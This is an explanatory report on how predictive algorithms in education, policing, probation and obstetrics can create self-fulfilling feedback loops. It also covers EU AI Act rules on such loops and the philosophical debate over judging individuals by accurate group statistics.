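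The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* reports that, in data from public universities, the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the schools The Markup examined used race as an input, and at several of them race was among the variables that most influenced the score. A function called Major Explorer showed advisers how a student's risk might fall in a different, "less risky" major.

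Experts told The Markup that this combination was likely to push Black students out of mathematics, science and engineering. The claim is plausible, but it is based on the software's design and the disparity in scores, not on a count of students who changed major after a warning. The first two steps of the loop are therefore well documented, but the treatment and its outcome are not.

The harm might not show up in the university's own figures. In a hypothetical example, the software gives 100 engineering students a 60% chance of graduating if they stay and a 75% chance if they switch to an easier major. If all of them switch and the forecasts are right, 75 graduate instead of 60. An administrator would call the software a success because the graduation rate rises, but there are 60 fewer engineering graduates. The choice of outcome matters because the same advice can be self-defeating for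 dropout and self-fulfilling for the group's absence from engineering.

EAB replied that it was committed to equity, that its partner schools disagreed about using demographic data, and that it was asking them to review their use of it. The company marketed the scores as a way to direct help to the students who needed it most. An adviser who arranged tutoring for a student with a high score would be using the score as intended. However, staff rarely received training in how to interpret the scores, so advisers probably responded to them differently.

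Texas A&M University, where administrators had not known that race was an input, announced that it would take the scores off advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. The University of Houston made no changes. Iris Palmer, a higher education specialist at the think tank New America, doubted that removing race would solve the problem, because an algorithm can infer race from a combination of postcode, high school and family income. Even without race as an input, the software can move people out of engineering if it still suggests easier majors to students with high scores, though perhaps not in the same proportions.

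### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin used similar predictions for a more clearly helpful purpose. From 2012 to 2023, its education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated a middle-grade pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The models used over 40 features, including race, gender, family income and test scores. School counsellors used the results mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first.

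*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on over 200,000 pupils. The labels separated pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70%, still a majority, of those labelled high-risk.

As with any prediction people act on, these figures cannot show whether the warnings helped. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils just above and below the cutoffs between categories. The system labelled a pupil high risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%, so a pupil with a score of 75% got the label and one with 76% did not. Two such pupils otherwise hardly differ, so if graduation rates jump at that point, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this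 comparison a regression discontinuity design.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating" prophecy, which this report calls a self-defeating prediction. Both estimates suggest that the label raised graduation. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The result gives clearer evidence about harm, because the label is unlikely to have lowered graduation by more than about 2 points at this cutoff. This is evidence against the fear that such a label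 badly discourages pupils or their teachers. It does not cover pupils far below the cutoff, who had the same label and may have experienced it differently.

The effect may be uncertain because schools had little guidance on how to act on the scores. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it gave no prescriptive guidelines. Nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response. Two-thirds of districts logged in regularly, but that does not show that any pupil got a tutor. In an earlier randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on the other outcomes.

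Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, the scores unexpectedly underestimated white pupils' chances by more than non-white pupils'. The average score was around 35% for white pupils and around 60% for non-white pupils. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached white pupils before equally at-risk non-white pupils. The worry about Navigate was that Black students got too many high-risk ratings, while the worry here is that non-white pupils got too few. Both worries can be right, because a high-risk rating harms a student if it leads to advice to give up a subject and helps if it leads to extra support.

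The scores were also far too pessimistic, since pupils with a score of 35% could have an 80% chance of graduating. Most of this 45-point gap probably comes from the way the models produced their scores. A supporter of the system might cite the gap as proof that the warnings worked, because van Amsterdam and colleagues find that a loss of calibration can be a sign that a prediction has changed the outcome. But the estimated effect of the warnings is 5 points, which is much too small to explain the gap.

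In Wisconsin's system, the effects of past predictions could influence later ones, because the department trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results were known. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the last three of those five groups had received scores. If the warnings had helped those pupils, the new model would have rated similar pupils as lower risk and might not have flagged them. The effect of the warnings is too uncertain to tell whether this happened.

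Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on features of schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils ranked lowest by the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those ranked lowest by the second. Both rates are low enough for an intervention to add 5 percentage points, so they argue that either method would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount. The Markup (2023) quotes Perdomo calling the simpler method "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

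Sending help to pupils based on their school's record means judging them by a group statistic. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, so smaller classes there could reach many pupils without labelling any of them. But this approach overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. The case for it also depends on Wisconsin's strong segregation between districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

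### College charts made from earlier applications

Naviance, a tool available to more than 40% of American high school students, shows a chart for each college but makes no explicit prediction. Each dot on the chart represents a recent applicant from the student's own school, positioned by grades and test score and coloured by whether the college accepted them. Dashed lines mark the average grades and test score of those accepted. To protect privacy, Naviance shows a college's chart only if enough earlier students from the student's school applied there.

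*Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching* (Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) studied 70,900 applicants from 220 public high schools, comparing those who applied before and after their school adopted a tool that showed past admissions outcomes. "Undermatching" means applying only to colleges that are less competitive than the student's test scores would justify. Among the strongest quarter of students, undermatching rose from 15% to 24% after adoption. The best college on a student's list was also slightly worse, with a graduation rate about 2 percentage points lower and about $7,000 less spending per student.

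The increase was greatest among students near the bottom of this top group. Before their schools had Naviance, students with a score of 31 out of 36 on the ACT admission test undermatched about as often as those with 35. Afterwards, they did so almost twice as often as those with 35. The charts were accurate but still led some students to aim too low. Tomkins and colleagues suggest that these students saw they were below a college's average and gave up, although around half of admitted students are necessarily below it.

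The comparison controlled for students' characteristics and their school but not for the year, and most of the districts bought Naviance in 2016. If top students everywhere became more cautious around then, some of the increase would have happened anyway. The undermatching rate in 47 Florida schools jumped when they adopted the tool, which supports the view that Naviance contributed to the increase, but these schools all adopted it in the same year.

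Naviance comes closer to a complete loop than the other systems here, because its charts influence where students apply, and those applications supply the data for the next charts. Suppose a chart appears only for colleges with at least ten earlier applicants from a school, and twelve of the school's students have applied to a local college and eight to a famous one. More students apply to the local college after seeing its chart, so the chart continues to appear. The famous college still has no chart, and the school gathers too little evidence to learn how its students would do there. The group affected by this learning loop is everyone who attends the school.

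The Florida data fit this account. After their schools adopted Naviance, top students applied more often to less competitive in-state colleges and less often to selective national ones. Tomkins and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason, and they did not test whether one year's applications changed the next year's charts enough to matter. The increase in undermatching lasted into the second year, but a steady effect of the charts would also produce that without a feedback loop.

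An earlier study by Christine Mulhern found that the tool also led more students to attend four-year colleges, especially Black, Hispanic and lower-income students who would otherwise have gone to community college. For these students, the charts seem to have worked against a gap between groups. Tomkins and colleagues suggest replacing the average score with the range of scores at which a college is realistic, and adding regional or national figures so that students see more than their own school's history.

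### Profiling and the prison population

Software for police forces revived an older debate about profiling. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that if police concentrate on a group with a higher offending rate, the group's share of prisoners will exceed its share of offenders. He called this the ratchet effect, a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine). In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi calls the underlying mathematical model basic but compelling.

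In an invented example, group B makes up 20% of a population, and 8% of its members carry drugs, compared with 6% of everyone else. B therefore accounts for 25% of offenders. In the first year, the police search people at random. Each year after that, they set B's share of searches to its share of the offenders caught the year before.

| Year | B's share of searches | B's share of offenders caught | B's share of all offenders |
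|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 37% | 44% | 25% |

The first year's statistic is correct, and nobody's behaviour changes afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as in the urn model, with groups of people instead of districts. If courts imprison everyone who is caught, the mix of groups in prison differs more each year from the mix among offenders. A prison record could then make it harder for people in group B to find legal work, so part of the exaggerated difference in offending would become real.

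Harcourt's complaint does not depend on growth over time, so it applies even to competent police who would not make this mistake. Every year they find drugs on 8% of the people they search in group B and 6% of the others, and they can see from these constant rates that nothing has changed. If they still permanently devote half of their searches to group B, B will make up 57% of those caught every year but only 25% of offenders.

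The example also leaves out deterrence. If people in group B stop carrying drugs because they expect a search, B's share of offenders falls, and profiling looks more useful. Harcourt replied that the effect on total offending depends on how each group responds. Suppose there are 1,600 offenders in group B and 4,800 outside it. If profiling deters 5% of the offenders in B, and lighter policing of everyone else raises offending outside B by 3%, there are 80 fewer offenders in B and 144 more outside it, so the total rises by 64. The result depends entirely on the two percentages. In a review of Harcourt's book, Moskos found this part intriguing "more as theory than as practice".

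Harcourt acknowledged that American police search records lack the data needed to test the ratchet precisely, namely the groups' true offending rates and how much people change their behaviour in response to policing. His argument therefore shows that a group's share of prisoners is a poor measure of its share of crime wherever police profile, but not how large the error is in any actual prison system.

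### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 allowed the Los Angeles police to measure the effect of predictions directly. Officers received a daily map of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a crime analyst chose them on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which. Lum and Isaac later applied the same algorithm to drug arrests in the Oakland simulation, but the trial used it to forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

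The original evaluation reported that, at the average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, though the difference could have been due to chance. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to compare arrests. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts', either across the divisions or inside the target areas. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days.

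Inside the target areas, however, police made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm had chosen the areas. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm being better at finding places with a lot of crime. Arrests per reported crime were no higher in the algorithm's areas, which supports their explanation.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' areas | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's areas |
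|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill is statistically significant. The calculation counts crimes of every type, and some, such as drug possession, may enter the records because an officer was there to notice them. If so, extra patrols would raise both recorded crimes and arrests, and the ratio between them would look normal.

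The trial is good evidence that replacing these analysts with this algorithm did not change who got arrested. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops. The analysts were also predicting crime, so the comparison would not reveal a bias they shared with the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues note that they could not tell whether arrests were biased on both algorithm days and analyst days. Because the trial switched methods from day to day, both methods also drew on the same growing record of crime. If patrols on one day had distorted that record, the distortion would have affected both the algorithm's map and the analyst's.

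A runaway feedback loop was less likely from the start because the system used data on burglaries and car thefts, most of which victims report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be justified if a police force uses data on arrests, or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. Arrests were twice as high in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts' areas, so a system that learned from arrests would have received twice as much new evidence of crime in the algorithm's areas.

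Arrests make up 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, which number about 1.5 million a year. The trial did not measure stops and searches, which might have increased without leading to more arrests, although Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely.

### More recent evidence on police and probation software

According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the results of predictive policing became more modest as the tests became more rigorous. Atlanta reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two areas that tried PredPol, the commercial version of the Los Angeles algorithm, while it rose elsewhere. Such comparisons can mislead because police tend to try new software where crime is unusually high and likely to fall anyway. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful reduction in property crime.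 R Street also notes that several researchers who wrote the favourable Los Angeles evaluation had a financial stake in PredPol.

Deterrence would weaken the feedback loop by offsetting some of the extra records that patrols produce. Most of the simulations assume no deterrence, and the Shreveport result somewhat supports that assumption for property crime.

The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that a person would reoffend. A recent official investigation found that the algorithm estimated the risk incorrectly in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and carried a risk of discrimination, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it.

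An algorithm built on outdated data can preserve a difference between groups without any feedback, as can a language model trained on decades-old text. A reoffending score could still influence behaviour, for instance if it leads to stricter supervision and officers then notice more breaches of the rules, but the investigation's finding about accuracy does not show that this happens. An error rate measured after officials have acted on the scores also cannot distinguish bad predictions from successful prevention.

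### A calculator for births after a caesarean

Women who have had a caesarean can plan another for their next birth or attempt a vaginal birth. A successful vaginal birth usually means an easier recovery, but an attempt that ends in an emergency caesarean is riskier than a planned caesarean. In 2007 the obstetrician William Grobman and colleagues published a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth from her age, body mass index, previous births, the reason for her first caesarean, and whether she was African American or Hispanic.

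The calculator adds up a score and converts it into a probability. Being African American lowered the score by 0.671, and being Hispanic lowered it by 0.680. Either reduction roughly halves the odds of success. For a 30-year-old woman with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth and a first caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the estimate was 75% if she was white and 60% if she was African American or Hispanic.

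The lower figures matched the data, in which African American and Hispanic women who attempted a vaginal birth had succeeded less often. But the calculator came with no biological explanation for the difference, which may have come partly from how hospitals had treated these women. A doctor who expects an attempt to fail may turn to surgery sooner, and the attempt then counts as a failure. Darshali Vyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the calculator could discourage the same women from trying, when Black women in the United States already had more caesareans than white women.

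Suppose 75% of attempts at vaginal birth would succeed in each of two groups, but the calculator gives women in the second group lower scores, so only 40 of 100 try, compared with 60 of 100 in the first. The first group will have 45 vaginal births and the second 30. A hospital will see this large gap if it compares all births, but not if it compares only attempts. Retraining the calculator on attempts would then correct it, provided that the women who tried were typical of their group. Retraining would not correct it if doctors also gave up on attempts sooner in the second group.

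In 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a new version of the calculator that replaced race and ethnicity with treatment for chronic high blood pressure. Its overall accuracy was similar to the old version's. Both versions were built from the same registry of births from around 2000, before the calculator existed. The calculator could not have influenced those births, so retraining did not create a feedback loop. Any loop would have had to run through the expectations of doctors and patients.

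Removing race from the formula raised the estimates for many Black and Hispanic women, but the effect on their care is much less certain. The change is not evidence that the gap in caesareans has narrowed, because a higher estimate affects a birth only if it changes what a doctor offers or what a woman chooses. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has said that a low estimate should not by itself prevent a woman from trying for a vaginal birth, so some doctors may have given the old estimates little weight. A simple comparison of births before and after 2021 would also reflect the pandemic and wider changes in maternity care.

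### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It also requires suitable measures against any such loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*). The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include systems in education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

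This duty is not yet in force. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
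| Duty to address feedback loops (Article 15), uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty, AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Private organisations that already use a high-risk system when the duty begins will have to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly.

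Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. It therefore does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity, though such software counts as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines also exclude forecasts about places that involve no profiling of individuals, so the ban would not stop a police force from using software like that in Los Angeles. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that using historical crime data to predict other people's behaviour can reinforce biases. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action.

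The wording of Article 15 may leave gaps too. It clearly covers software that updates itself as it operates. It less clearly covers a system like Wisconsin's, where officials trained a new model each year, and does not obviously cover a fixed formula like the birth calculator, even if doctors' reliance on the formula affects patients. The article also refers to "biased" outputs, but a self-fulfilling prediction can be perfectly calibrated. A developer who tested only whether forecasts matched outcomes in each group could find no bias in the retrained hospital model described by van Amsterdam and colleagues, even though patients were dying because of how the hospital used it.

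## Whether it is wrong to judge a person by an accurate group statistic

European law requires developers to deal with biased outputs, but a prediction can count against a group and still be accurate. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether it is wrong to act on such a prediction. In an invented case, 60% of the men who start a college's engineering course finish it, but only 20% of the women do. The figures are correct, and the college's counsellor knows them. When a woman asks whether she should enrol, the counsellor has to decide whether to take her gender into account.

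### The case for using base rates

Suppose for now that the advice has no effect on who finishes. The college also has an aptitude test. Among people who would finish the course, 80% pass the test, and among those who would not, 20% pass.

Of 100 women, 20 would finish and 80 would not. Sixteen from each group pass the test, so a woman who passes has a 50% chance of finishing. The same calculation gives 86% for a man who passes. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the counsellor ignores gender, everyone who passes gets an estimate of 73%, which is 23 points too high for the women and 13 points too low for the men.

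Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) quotes several authors who see nothing wrong with judging people by accurate group statistics. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer acknowledges that many people think it wrong to rely on statistically sound generalisations that have exceptions, but replies that this belief "may not even be plausible". The philosopher Michael Levin argues that people "must always be judged by the classes to which they belong".

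Levin's point applies even to a counsellor who promises to look only at the woman's test result, because every prediction about a person relies on information about similar people. The result is informative only because the counsellor knows how earlier students with similar results did, and those students are a group too.

Doctors rely on such classes all the time. In Econlib's *Please, Doctor, Treat Me Like a Statistic!*, the economist Bryan Caplan endorses Charles Lambdin's reply to the common claim that group statistics don't apply to individuals. Lambdin writes that "uncertainty is exactly why statistics apply to individuals", because they give the best available guess. A patient who wants the right diagnosis has good reason to want the doctor to use them.

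The comparison with medicine supports telling the woman about the 50% chance, since she may want to know it before she spends a year on the course. It gives less support to a college that uses the figure to refuse her a place, because she and the college may want different things.

A figure that is accurate for one group can be inaccurate for another group the same person belongs to. The 20% figure may be right for women in general but much too low for women who have already studied physics. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an argument by Lily Hu that an imperfect prediction cannot be calibrated for every group at once.

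### Two kinds of equal treatment

Suppose the counsellor recommends the course to anyone whose estimated chance of finishing is above 60%. The table shows the results for 100 men and 100 women.

| Basis of the estimate | Women recommended | Men recommended | Not recommended, but would finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and gender | 0 | 56 | 20 of 20 women, 12 of 60 men |
| Test only | 32 | 56 | 4 of 20 women, 12 of 60 men |

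If the counsellor includes gender in the estimate, a given estimate corresponds to the same chance of finishing for everyone, but the counsellor recommends no women. If the counsellor uses only the test, they overlook 20% of the women and 20% of the men who would finish, but a recommended woman has a 50% chance of finishing while a recommended man has an 86% chance.

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, software that many American states and localities use to estimate whether people will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, but among those who did not reoffend, Black people were much more likely to have received a high score. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect prediction can almost never achieve both kinds of equality when the groups' base rates differ.

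Philosophers disagree about what fairness requires. Brian Hedden argues that a score must mean the same thing in every group. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think that decision-makers must care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the balance of errors as a sign that the decision-makers do not.

If the counsellor ignores gender, 32 more women get a recommendation, of whom 16 would finish the course and 16 would not. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad failing the course is compared with never trying it, which the completion rates don't measure. Schauer himself accepts that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports, for example, screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden.

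### What people say and what they do

In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) studied how people handle this conflict by telling 574 volunteers about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Base rates make Jonathan more likely to be the doctor, because more doctors are men, but many people think it fairer to favour neither.

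When the researchers asked directly, most volunteers said that both were equally likely to be the doctor. The volunteers also took an Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task used in the studies of French cashiers and Italian pupils. Their average score was −0.43, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative scores indicate an association between Jonathan and "doctor".

Some of the volunteers then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, which made the base rate irrelevant. When asked, they accepted that she was the doctor, but their average score on a second test was −0.20, which meant they still linked Jonathan with "doctor". The result was similar for a scientist and an artist, and for a man and a woman with the made-up names Lapper and Affina. When both people were men, scores on the second test matched the facts.

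Cao and Banaji conclude that implicit beliefs are relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype, but their figures allow a milder reading, that the facts changed the volunteers' scores but not enough to reverse a strong association. After the first experiment, the scores of volunteers who had learned that Elizabeth was the doctor and those who had learned that Jonathan was differed by 0.23, compared with an equivalent difference of 0.16 in the experiment with two men. The facts therefore seem to have had at least as much effect in the first experiment as in the one with two men. The experiments did not test whether these associations affect decisions, such as whom a counsellor encourages.

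Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, found a similar conflict using only direct questions. Participants considered a man and a woman who had each performed surgery and judged which was more likely to be a doctor. Since some nurses also perform minor surgery and more doctors are men than women, the statistical answer is the man. But 93% of the 199 participants said the two were equally likely. They gave someone who chose the man an average rating of 2.3 on seven-point scales of fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence.

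Other participants, who each estimated the probability for only one person, gave a man who had performed surgery an 86% chance of being the doctor and a woman who had done so a 78% chance. In a further experiment, the same people first judged a man who had talked to air traffic control more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had done so, and then criticised someone for reasoning in the same way about doctors.

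This inconsistency does not show which judgement is right. Cao and colleagues suggest that participants may have criticised the speaker because they thought a person who said such a thing was more likely to be sexist than to be reasoning from statistics. The criticism also depended on the job. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of participants themselves chose the man, and their ratings of someone else who did so were close to neutral.

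Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, quotes Schauer's suggestion that bans on sex discrimination require people to underuse generalisations about gender because they would otherwise exaggerate and overuse them. On this view, a college could forbid its counsellors to consider gender even though it is informative. The finding that people can hold on to a stereotype after it stops being relevant gives this argument some support, but it applies less well to software, which can give a statistic exactly the weight that the data support.

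### Treating people as individuals

Many people would object that the counsellor should treat the woman as an individual. Beeghly examines this principle through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter popular with young gay people, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff refused anyone who looked gay. Campaigners replied in a leaflet that staff should judge each person by their behaviour. Their complaint would have been valid even if gay customers had been rowdier on average.

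The principle is hard to state without forbidding too much. If it is always wrong to judge people by their group, then a lost five-year-old does wrong by assuming that someone in a shop uniform works there and will help. Beeghly calls this the "problem of absurdity" and discusses two narrower versions of the principle that avoid it.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A counsellor who quotes the 20% without looking at the woman's test result violates this principle. But the principle covers statistical information too, so a counsellor who knows the result should still take her gender into account if it remains informative. The counsellor would then tell her 50%, rather than 20% or 73%.

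Eidelson's version, from an earlier book, is about autonomy and has two conditions. The counsellor should give reasonable weight to evidence of how the woman has shaped her own life, such as her years repairing motorbikes, and should not belittle her ability to make her own choices. "Few women finish" meets the second condition because it leaves open what she will do, but "women can't help giving up" does not.

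Beeghly argues that neither version explains what is wrong with stereotyping in general. Her counterexample is a man who grew up in a closed sect and sees gay protesters from a passing bus. He thinks of them as degenerates and has no reasonable way to learn more. He may satisfy both principles, but his judgement is still wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen's version also doesn't explain why ignoring available information about a person wrongs that person, when ignoring available information about a cup does not wrong the cup.

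Beeghly concludes that the principle can identify only some wrongful stereotyping, and that its force comes from other values, such as respect. It gives the counsellor a good reason to look at the woman's record and ask about her plans, but only a weak reason to disregard an accurate statistic after doing both.

### Adding to an earlier injustice

A different objection starts from why few women finish. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that there is a reason against any action that would compound an earlier injustice. An action compounds an injustice if it worsens the harm to the victim and the person acting uses the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for the action.

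Hellman's clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more for life insurance. The abuse then costs her money as well. In another example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school failed to teach. Although the employer is judging her skills rather than her schooling, Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice.

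Better data do not remove this objection. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased performance reviews, from injustice that accurate data reflect, such as low earnings that result from discrimination. More accurate measurement can fix the first problem but not the second. Using more variables may not help either. If a lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status, an applicant who has faced discrimination at work may do badly on all three because of it.

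In the counsellor's case, Hellman's objection applies only if women drop out because of an injustice, such as earlier teachers discouraging them or the department treating them badly. The counsellor will rarely know this for certain, and Hellman accepts that the objection is weaker when injustice is less likely to be the cause.

Other considerations can also outweigh the reason. Hellman suggests that it may matter only at the margins, for example when an applicant's skills are slightly below a competitor's. If the woman would probably fail and be left with a large debt, the counsellor may have to warn her even if her poor prospects are unjust.

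In *Reed v. Reed*, a real case that resembles the counsellor's, the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. As Eidelson reports, the assumption behind the law may well have been accurate in 1970, when men on average had more business experience. Schauer attributes this difference to generations of women having been steered away from business. Hellman argues that the law compounded this injustice by holding women's lack of experience against them.

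### Whether the past or the future matters

Eidelson agrees that accurate predictions can be troubling but thinks Hellman gives the wrong explanation. He attributes the problem to what he calls patterned inequality, which is inequality that follows visible lines such as race or gender. He argues that the pattern itself does harm, however it arose. One reason is the loop that Coate and Loury modelled, in which low expectations of a group discourage its members from acquiring skills. Where a group lives apart from others, one member's bad luck also reduces the contacts and opportunities of the rest. Stigma can make the public less sympathetic too, and Eidelson contrasts the American responses to crack use in Black communities and opioid use in white ones.

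Selection by merit usually reproduces such a pattern, because having fewer opportunities leaves people less qualified on average. Eidelson's objection would therefore apply even if an all-knowing employer picked the people who would perform best. Real predictions strengthen the pattern, because the most able members of a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising in advance. In the table above, women are a quarter of the people who would finish the course, but they get no recommendations when the estimate includes gender.

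To test Hellman's view, Eidelson imagines a prison that uses a personality test to decide on early release. One prisoner gets a bad result because of childhood abuse. The prison has no interest in this history, and the test would be just as useful in a world without abuse. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this prisoner the same as it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their situation. If that is right, acting on a trait is not wrong merely because the trait has an unjust origin.

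Eidelson concludes that critics of predictive algorithms should look at how decisions affect the wider distribution of resources, opportunities and status, not at how each person came to have their place in it. He quotes a reply from Hellman, who maintains her view and suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also rejects Hellman's explanation. He thinks a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the same intuitions better. Suppose two women have both suffered serious injustice and have the same low chance of finishing the course, one because of the injustice and the other because of an unrelated illness. Hellman's principle gives the counsellor a special reason to avoid harming the first, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen's duty applies to both. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust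 World*, he also argues that a decision can compound an injustice without showing any disrespect.

These criticisms are strongest when the decision depends on something like a test result, which would be useful even in a just world. They are weaker against a counsellor who uses gender itself, because gender might not predict anything about the course if women had not faced injustice. Eidelson accepts that his argument may not refute Hellman's account of direct sex discrimination, but he thinks patterned inequality may explain those cases better.

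Eidelson objects mainly to a harmful social pattern, so his view does not give the woman who asks for advice a personal complaint against the counsellor. His objection also depends on whether acting differently would actually reduce the pattern. In his example, a bank relaxes its lending rules to include more Black borrowers. If many of them default and lose their homes, the original rules may have been better for reducing the inequality. Similarly, encouraging women to take the course would not reduce the pattern if most of them failed it and left with debts.

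Both views also require a judgement about which inequalities are unjust or harmful, and people disagree about that. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* proposes a much stricter test, under which people should call an algorithm biased only if using it would violate even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice.

### When the counsellor helps to cause the statistic

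The example has so far assumed that the counsellor's advice has no effect on who finishes. Suppose instead that the counsellor has been discouraging women for years, and that those who enrol anyway start with less confidence and get less help. With the encouragement that men receive, 35% of women would finish instead of 20%. The counsellor's practice would then cause 15 points of the 40-point gap in completion rates between men and women.

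Accuracy is now a weaker defence, because the counsellor can no longer say that the advice doesn't affect the figures. The 20% completion rate is for women whom the counsellor discourages, so using it as the reason to discourage them is circular. A complete forecast would tell the woman that women's completion rate is 20% with discouragement and 35% with encouragement. As in the earlier examples of loops, people can miss the second figure because the first is accurate.

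The counsellor is also more to blame than the insurer or the employer in Hellman's examples, who add to harm that other people caused. The counsellor's own advice helped to produce the disadvantage that the counsellor cites. This argument applies however the difference began, even if women first fell behind by chance in one early year.

The advice may still be right despite the loop. Even a 35% chance may be too low to justify the fees, or the college may have too few tutors to support everyone. The counsellor can defend the advice on such grounds, but has to compare what would happen to the woman with and without it. The other 25 points of the gap would remain even with equal encouragement. For that part, accuracy is as good a defence as before, and critics have to rely on objections such as Hellman's or Eidelson's.

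The argument fails completely if the advice makes no difference, for example because women drop out for lack of a physics course that the counsellor cannot provide. The case is less clear when one adviser has a negligible effect on the statistic. Suppose the 20% is a national figure based on 10,000 women, and the counsellor discourages 20 of them, lowering each woman's chance of finishing by 15 points. The national rate falls by only 0.03 points, so the counsellor is hardly responsible for the statistic, but is still responsible for the about three women who will fail to finish because of the advice.

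Hundreds of counsellors who give the same advice can together produce the national figure, even though no single counsellor noticeably affects it. One who stopped giving that advice would still help the women in that office. A professional body or a software company can change the advice that thousands of students receive, so it has much less excuse for treating the statistic as something it can't influence.

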